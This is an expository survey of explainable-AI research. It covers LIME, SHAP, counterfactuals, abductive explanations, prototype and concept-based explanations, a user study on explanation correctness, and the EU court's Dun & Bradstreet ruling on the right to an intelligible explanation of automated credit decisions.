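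Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP don't meet the standard for minimalist idealization. In one comparison, the best method reached only about 85% agreement with the black box, and LIME often scored lower. Sullivan thinks even 80% may be too low for anyone who wants the actual reason for a decision, though it may be enough for finding bugs. Other researchers built models for which LIME and SHAP failed to reveal the most important feature, which suggests that the methods don't reliably satisfy elimination either.

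Sullivan knew of no experiment that captures the elimination rule, but Ignatiev and colleagues had already used a solver to test almost the same thing, and LIME often failed their tests.

The map rule, by contrast, is too strict. A readable surrogate that satisfied it for every input could replace the black box, which brings back Rudin's dilemma. The ideal gas law would fail an equivalent test because it is inaccurate at high pressure. A fairer rule would require agreement only within a range of inputs that the provider must disclose to users.

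### Why counterfactual explanations can also mislead

Supporters of counterfactual explanations sometimes say that such explanations can't be false, because they come from the black box itself. Sullivan replies that a program still has to choose a few counterfactuals out of many, and this choice involves a judgment about which differences matter.

The purposes of an explanation can conflict. Someone may want to know why a bank refused a loan, or may want *recourse*, meaning advice on how to get a different decision. If an applicant's gender made the greatest difference, the bank can't include it in recourse, because it can't advise an applicant to change gender. It might instead recommend paying off some debt. This may be good advice, but as an account of the decision it would conceal discrimination.

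Recourse also depends on how features affect one another outside the model. Suppose a counterfactual shows that an applicant would be approved if they earned $200 more. A new job might provide the money but reset the applicant's job tenure to zero, and the bank would then refuse again. A method can ignore such connections if it is only meant to explain the model, but good advice requires some knowledge of cause and effect in the world. Sullivan cites a survey which found that most recourse methods don't aim for it.

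Several fixes are possible. Providers can present recourse as a recommendation and test whether people find it feasible, rather than whether they understand the model. Researchers can build approximate causal knowledge into the search, as one method already does with probabilities. They can also develop tests that match the rule they intend to satisfy.

A more ambitious remedy is to use several imperfect explanations together. Chemists use two theories of chemical bonds that make incompatible assumptions, because each captures something the other leaves out. Engineers could similarly combine LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals. This might also make manipulation harder, since an attack designed against LIME didn't work against SHAP. But someone would need a rule for weighing conflicting answers, and several explanations at once can confuse people, so Sullivan thinks this may suit only engineers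 who audit models. A simple vote wouldn't resolve the conflicts, because the methods can correctly answer different questions. In the two-feature model, SHAP gives feature 2 more weight, while the smallest counterfactual changes feature 1.

Finally, local XAI may need its own theory of idealization. Scientists usually ignore local details to find general patterns, whereas LIME distorts the general pattern to describe a model's behavior near one input. Sullivan suggests this may be a practice of "hasty generalization", but says researchers would have to justify the practice before claiming success by its standards.

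### Explanations as statistics

Rudin suggested an easy fix for misleading explanations, which is to call them "summary statistics" or "trends" instead. Bordt and colleagues develop a similar idea into a general view of the field. They define a *statistic of a function* as a rule F that takes a function f, a probability distribution D and a data point x, and returns one or more numbers:

F(f, D, x).

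LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and counterfactual searches all fit this definition, as do error rates and fairness measures. On this view, a SHAP score is no more a failed imitation of a model than an average income is a failed imitation of anyone's income. The score is useful only if it has an *interpretation*, meaning that it makes an intuitive idea precise and people know how the score relates to that idea.

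Bordt and colleagues describe two ways to argue for an interpretation. One is to show that independent attempts to define an idea all lead to the same result, as happened with the idea of a computable function. The other is to list the properties that any good definition should have and prove that only one formula has them all. They judge that counterfactuals have an interpretation, because a counterfactual shows what would need to change for a different prediction, and that anchors have one too. They judge that most feature attribution methods don't, because these methods are all meant to measure which features are important but give very different results.

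Disagreement shows that the methods can't all measure the same thing, but each could still measure something definite. Exact SHAP scores, for example, divide the gap between the output and the average output among the features. Shapley's theorem looks like the second kind of argument, but someone still has to choose how to define the worth of a feature set, and that choice determines the question. Bordt and colleagues are therefore right to ask that the question be stated first, even if their verdict on attribution methods is too general.

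Bordt and colleagues expect misreadings to continue, because scientists still misread much simpler statistics. People often mistake a p-value for the probability that a hypothesis is true, when it is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the hypothesis were true. A typical error in XAI is to infer that a model is fair because a protected feature has a score of zero, instead of using a measure of fairness. They also doubt that any single statistic could capture something as broad as trust or understanding, so they would probably find Páez's goal too vague to guide the design of a method.

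### The dispute in medicine

The accusation of "fool's gold" was about doctors, who have to decide whether to act on a system's output. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) reviews the case made by Babic and colleagues and other critics. Besides objecting that post hoc methods only approximate a system's reasoning, Ghassemi and colleagues pointed out that an explanation isn't a justification. Even a perfect account of how a system arrived at a diagnosis wouldn't show that the diagnosis is right. This also applies to explanations with logical guarantees.

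Hatherley and colleagues accept that the explanations are approximate but argue they can still be useful. They cite a study in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the AI system came with heat maps than when it did not, though they also mention studies in which explanations made matters worse. A doctor who can predict how a system's output would change with the input has some understanding of its causes and effects, and can better judge how much weight to give the output. Hospitals can add what other authors call *institutional explanations*, which cover who built the system, how they tried to avoid bias and how they worked with the people who use it.

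Better diagnoses are a good reason to use heat maps, but they don't show that the maps aren't rationalizations. A heat map that drew attention to the right part of the lung could help a radiologist even if the system had relied on something else.

Hatherley and colleagues also accuse the critics of a double standard. Human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgment, and people rely on them anyway. This comparison may justify tolerating some inaccuracy, but human explanations can also be rationalizations.

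One of their own footnotes provides a useful way to recognize a rationalization. A manager turns down a proposal, citing a lack of money, but is really worried about losing influence. Lack of money may be a good reason to turn it down, but the manager would still refuse if money became available, so the stated reason can't guide anyone who wants a different decision.

The same check works on models. If someone says that the two-feature model's output was 1 because feature 2 was 1, we can change feature 2 and see that the output stays the same. An explanation that cites feature 1 passes the check, because changing feature 1 changes the output. The check can fail when an output has two sufficient reasons, as when an applicant has both high income and high savings. It also doesn't reveal the steps of the computation. But we can use it to separate many good explanations from bad ones without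 deciding whether the method is post hoc.

### From the model to the world

Scientists often explain a model because they hope to learn about whatever the model predicts, such as a disease or the climate. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, argued that approximate explanations can give justified scientific understanding if scientists acknowledge the approximation and test the results. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, examine how far such an inference can go when the explanation is as good as possible. They represent it as a chain,

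f ← h ← g,

where the model h approximates the phenomenon f, and the explanation g approximates the model. Reliability means that the model's predictions match what happens. Oh and Jin argue that even perfect reliability and perfect faithfulness don't show that the phenomenon works as the explanation describes.

Their first case comes from networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect COVID-19 in chest x-rays. The heat maps highlighted some areas unrelated to the disease, including the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The networks did rely on these markers, since swapping the marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The markers helped to tell positive and negative images apart because the two sets came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their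 performance. But the heat maps highlighted markers and diseased lung tissue in the same way, and researchers could tell which was spurious only because they knew about x-rays and where the images came from.

In the second case, the misleading feature predicts the disease in every population that anyone can test. For example, sick people might always lie differently from healthy ones during the x-ray. A model that relied on position would then make the same predictions as one that relied on signs of disease, so testing them on more data of the same kind could never distinguish them.

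In the third case, no feature is misleading and the model agrees with the phenomenon on every input, but it reaches the outcomes by different steps. The two decision trees that both compute the two-feature model differ in this way. If nature works like the tree that tests feature 1 first, and the scientist's model works like the tree that tests feature 2 first, the model's predictions are perfect, but a faithful description of its steps is wrong about nature.

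A scientist could require the model to follow a known causal structure, and a faithful explanation might then describe the phenomenon correctly. But that structure would have come from the scientist's prior knowledge, so the explanation wouldn't be evidence for it.

None of this makes the explanation a rationalization, since it may be entirely true of the model. The mistake is treating it as a finding about the world. The same argument applies to abductive explanations, because their proofs concern only the model. Oh and Jin allow that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest a hypothesis, if independent theory or evidence supports taking it seriously. In the positioning case, the decisive evidence would be a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. The existing data include no such patient, so researchers would have to alter an image or find a ward where everyone lies the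 same way.

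## Whether a correct explanation explains if people cannot use it

Principled methods risk giving explanations that a solver has proved true of the model but from which the person who asked learns nothing. This is the opposite failure from a rationalization, which can satisfy people without being true. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (Kim, 2018) gives the example of a kindergartner who asks a biomedical researcher why his brother has Down's syndrome. The researcher hands him a scientific paper about chromosome 21. On one family of theories, the paper explains the condition because it is the correct answer, even though the boy can't follow it. *Pragmatic* theories hold that an explanation must also be a good answer to give that listener.

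### Explanation as deduction

The best-known theory of the first kind comes from Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who argued in 1948 that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and particular conditions. For example, a copper rod got longer because copper expands when heated and somebody heated the rod. On this theory, an explanation needs only true premises and a conclusion that follows from them. According to *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021), this was the first theory of explanation, and critics consider it fatally flawed.

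An abductive explanation (AXp) has nearly the same form as an explanation in Hempel's account. The model's function takes the place of the law, the fixed feature values are the conditions, and the solver's proof is the deduction. In the two-feature model, the output is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1, and feature 1 is 1 in the input (1,1), so the output is 1. The classic counterexamples to Hempel's account might therefore apply to AXps.

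No man who regularly takes birth-control pills becomes pregnant, so we can validly deduce that a particular man who takes them won't, but the pills have nothing to do with it. AXps avoid citing the pills as an explanation because they contain no superfluous features. If a set contains both "man" and "takes the pill", the program can drop "takes the pill" because "man" alone guarantees the prediction.

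Dropping superfluous features doesn't always leave the right one. Suppose a model predicts that pregnancy is possible only for women who don't take the pill. For a man who takes the pill, "man" and "takes the pill" each guarantee the output, so each is an abductive explanation (AXp). A deletion algorithm that tries to drop "man" first will succeed and return "takes the pill". This explanation is correct for the model, which would give the same output for a woman on the pill. But Hempel's critics found it absurd, and the definition of an AXp gives no reason to prefer "man".

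The second counterexample is a flagpole. Its height and the angle of the sun explain the length of its shadow. The same geometry lets us deduce the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Now suppose a model estimates a pole's height as

height = length of shadow × tan(elevation of the sun).

For a 10-meter shadow with the sun at 45 degrees, the model outputs a height of 10 meters, and the only AXp contains both the shadow's length and the sun's angle. This AXp explains the output well, because the model calculates the height from the shadow, but it does not explain the pole's height, which somebody chose before there was any shadow.

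Background knowledge can reintroduce the flagpole problem into explanations of the model itself. In Yu and colleagues' three-feature example, the AXp included only a sign of what produced the output, much as a flagpole's shadow is a sign of its height.

### Whether abductive explanations are abduction

Abduction usually means reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would account for it, as when a doctor infers a disease from symptoms. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik et al., 2025) objects that researchers misuse the word when they apply it to abductive explanations (AXps), because each AXp is tied to one input and abduction isn't restricted to samples. Fixing a continuous feature at an exact value also leaves a region with no volume. AXps constrain each feature separately, so they can't express relationships between features, such as age and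 cholesterol in a model of heart attack risk.

Létoffé and colleagues reply with a short proof. In the standard logical definition, an abduction problem consists of a theory, some possible hypotheses and an observation. A solution is a set of hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, implies the observation. In the proof, the theory is the model, each hypothesis is "feature i has the instance's value", and the observation is "the output is the instance's output". The AXps are then exactly the solutions from which no hypothesis can be dropped.

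This settles the narrow question, since AXps are a special case of logical abduction, though an unusual one. The doctor doesn't know which disease the patient has and may guess wrong, whereas every hypothesis in an AXp is already known to be true of the instance. The program only has to select among known facts, so the consistency requirement is met automatically.

Labbaf and colleagues' more important point is that explanations could cover more inputs. They propose *space explanations*, which can be any logical formula φ such that

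for every input x: if φ(x) is true, then f(x) = c,

where c is the predicted class. A solver first proves that the instance can't belong to another class. A procedure called Craig interpolation then extracts from the proof a broader condition that still rules out the other classes. The table gives averages for a heart attack model with 13 features and 50 hidden neurons.

| Type of explanation | Features no longer fixed at one value | Conditions | Solver calls | Seconds |
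|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXp | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| AXp widened to intervals | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Space explanation | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |

The space explanations are fast to compute and general, but a patient would have to read 51 conditions, many of which may combine several features. Exhaustive simplification reduced one version to 3.8 conditions on average, in about 17 seconds. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, the explanations had between 209 and about 67,000 conditions, depending on the interpolation algorithm, and the simplification did not finish within the time limit.

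### Explanations with thousands of parts

Image explanations might be shorter if they used recognizable parts instead of pixels. A *prototype network* compares regions of an image with typical parts of training images, called prototypes, and explains its output by showing the closest matches. Developers often call such networks interpretable by design. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) asked how many matches are needed to guarantee the output.

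They illustrate the problem with a network that distinguishes two kinds of penguin. It has five prototypes, and a₁ to a₅ measure how strongly each appears in the image:

emperor = 10a₁ + 10a₂ + 7a₃

royal = 5a₃ + 10a₄ + 15a₅.

One image has the values 1, 3, 1, 8 and 2, so "royal" wins by 115 to 47. The strongest match is a₄, the royal penguin's beak, which the network gives as its explanation. But if the values were 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2, "emperor" would win by 137 to 115, even though the beak would still be the strongest match.

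Soria and colleagues look for a set of pairs, each consisting of an image region and a prototype, whose similarity scores guarantee the class. They avoid using a solver by working with distances. If d(z,p) is the distance between region z and prototype p, the distance to any other prototype q must satisfy

|d(z,p) − d(p,q)| ≤ d(z,q) ≤ d(z,p) + d(p,q).

Each known distance therefore limits the others. The program adds pairs until no other class can win within these limits, then removes any pair it doesn't need. The average numbers of pairs were as follows:

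| Images | Correctly classified | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 6.6 | 19.4 |
| Flowers | 394.8 | 973.5 |
| Pets | 748.9 | 18,130 |
| Cars | 992.1 | 31,633.6 |
| Birds | 670.9 | 98,000 |

For the misclassified birds and pets, the explanation contained every possible pair, so readers could not learn from it what mattered. An engineer could still use its length as a warning that the output may be wrong.

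Soria and colleagues call the length a "key finding" about prototype networks and deny that it is a limitation of their method, but they list it as one in their conclusion. The evidence better supports calling it a limitation. On handwritten digits, the method above needed 6.2 pairs on average, while another way of calculating the limits needed 675 for the same network. The program also has to rule out every combination of scores within the limits, including combinations that no image could produce, so some pairs may be needed only because the limits are loose. The penguin example is still a fair criticism of networks that present their few strongest matches as sufficient reasons, but the table can't show how many matches the networks need.

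### Explanations in human concepts

Another response is to express the explanation in words. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept-based AXp as a set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all others are erased from the network's internal representation of the image, with no smaller subset that does the same. The concepts come from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns a word such as "harbor" into a list of numbers, and a linear formula translates between CLIP's representations and the network's. Erasing a concept changes the representation so that it no longer points in that concept's direction.

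The results are easy to read. For some correctly classified photographs of ships, the concept "harbor" is enough to preserve the prediction, so a user can see that the network may be relying on the surroundings. A few short explanations cover most of the images that a network treats alike. But a single image can have thousands of explanations. One search method found more than 10,000 per image, on average, for satellite photographs of lakes that one network mistook for pasture.

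The guarantee is much weaker than that of an ordinary AXp. It covers only altered versions of one image's representation, so the network might classify another photograph of a harbor differently. It also depends on the vocabulary, which had 150 to 300 concepts in the experiments. If the network relies on something that no word in the vocabulary describes, the explanation can't include it.

The method of erasure matters too. One of the three methods often changed the predictions of the network VGG19 before it had erased anything, so the researchers dropped it for that network.

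Finally, the program erases all the concepts outside the explanation at once instead of testing every combination of them. With 300 concepts and a one-concept explanation, there would be 2²⁹⁹ combinations. The program assumes *monotonicity*, meaning that restoring a concept never changes the network's output from its original prediction to a different one. Canizales and colleagues support this assumption with experiments but have not proved it. If restoring "forest" could change the prediction from "ship" to "deer", the explanation "harbor" would be wrong even though it had passed the test.

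### Measuring whether correctness helps

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people benefit from more correct explanations. The 200 online participants were from the UK and the US, and all had at least a bachelor's degree. They saw irregular curves and had to predict whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. Each curve was a random walk of 200 points to which the researchers had added a 30-point peak (class A) or valley (class B). The random walk had peaks and valleys of its own, so the added one was hard to spot. A heat map highlighted the part of the curve that determined the class, but didn't show whether to look for a peak or a valley.

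The researchers simulated the AI by assigning the classes themselves, so they knew the correct explanation and could shift the highlighted region away from it by an exact amount. Each participant saw heat maps with one level of overlap. Participants practiced on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

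| Overlap with the correct region | Participants | Mean accuracy | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Participants did significantly worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, because the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. Dropping from 70% to 55% made no detectable difference, and the data rule out a further loss of 10 points or more. Baer and colleagues suspect a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, below which an explanation helps little.

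Even perfectly correct heat maps helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 predicted at least 80% of the curves correctly, while many others stayed near 50%. Only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern the AI used. The other 11 may have learned to use the heat map without understanding the rule, or may have been unable to put it into words.

The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the poor heat maps were useless or did harm by drawing attention to the wrong place. It also tested only one kind of heat map on one artificial task. Formal explanations could do better or worse, but someone who reads an AXp also has to work out what about the listed values mattered.

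Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. In the 70% and 55% groups, people could predict little better than by guessing, even though more than half of the highlighted area in their heat maps was right. Yet 40% and 37% of them, respectively, agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the fully correct group. Self-ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the explanations were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43) and mostly did not correlate otherwise. Baer and colleagues cite studies in which explanations increased trust even when they were wrong, though in others nonsensical explanations reduced it. A company that only asked its customers whether they were satisfied could easily mistake a useless explanation for a good one.

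### Requiring both proof and understanding

A definition of explanation can exclude both useless proofs and pleasing falsehoods by requiring that an explanation be correct and help someone understand. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as "provably correct" information that "measurably contributes" to the understanding of a representative member of a target group, taking into account the context and the goal. "Correct" here means deducible from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings.

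This standard is very demanding. LIME fails the first half. The 98,000 pairs for a misclassified bird would presumably fail the second half, and so would the paper about chromosome 21 if the target group were kindergartners. Even the perfectly correct heat maps might not qualify, because Leue and colleagues want an explanation to help any representative of the target group, and many participants stayed near chance.

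Leue and colleagues concede that neither requirement is necessary for something to be an explanation. They added the requirements because explanations based on false information are undesirable, and because they want standards an auditor could apply. They also admit that a completely correct model of a system's surroundings is hard to obtain. Their definition is therefore best read as a specification for engineers. It could suit a coffee machine that has to report why it didn't make the coffee, one of their examples, but it would disqualify most of what doctors and scientists call explanations.

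### Standards that depend on the question

Pluralists think no single standard fits every case. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argues that no answer a system could give is guaranteed to explain its decision to everyone. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, define an explanation relative to an audience, a language and a purpose. An engineer looking for a bug and a patient deciding on treatment may need different explanations of the same output.

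A pragmatic theory of explanation risks counting anything that works on its audience. Kim, who favors such theories for XAI, asks why one shouldn't then hypnotize doctors into trusting a diagnosis. He answers with the *grasp-ability test*, which requires that the listener can answer relevant what-if questions, that the explanation is reasonably accurate about how the system works, and that the listener's right answers aren't luck. The test allows simplifications but not fabrications, and it measures what listeners can do rather than how they feel.

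An explanation can pass this test for one question and fail it for another. In the two-feature model, the AXp for (1,1) lets people predict what happens if feature 2 changes, but not what happens if feature 1 does.

Merry and colleagues also propose combining rigor with readability by splitting an explanation into a claim and the evidence for it. A patient can understand that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by slowing the heart, while a pharmacologist checks the clinical trials behind the claim. Similarly, a bank could tell an applicant that income and existing debt were enough for the refusal, and an auditor could check the solver's proof. The kind of evidence may vary, as long as the audience has good reason to accept it. This approach works for short AXps, whose claims are simple even if their proofs are long, but it doesn't help when the claim itself has thousands of parts.

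### A legal standard of truth and intelligibility

European law already applies a standard with both elements. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 27, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a dispute in which a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit score from the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The firm told the customer that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting", but an Austrian court found that this didn't enable her to understand how the firm had arrived at her score.

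Another Austrian court then had to decide what the firm must disclose, and it appointed an expert. The information the expert said the firm should disclose included the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that the customer could check the information.

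The Austrian court asked the Court of Justice for guidance. According to the Court's non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Just handing over an algorithm is not a "sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation". The Court suggests it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

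This standard rules out a plausible story that doesn't match how the company decided, as well as a complete formula that the customer can't follow. It doesn't require a logical proof. The Court's suggestion is closest to a counterfactual explanation. A contrastive explanation would be less helpful because it doesn't state how large a change is needed.

If a company considers some of the information a trade secret, the ruling also requires it to give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which examines it and decides how much the customer may see.
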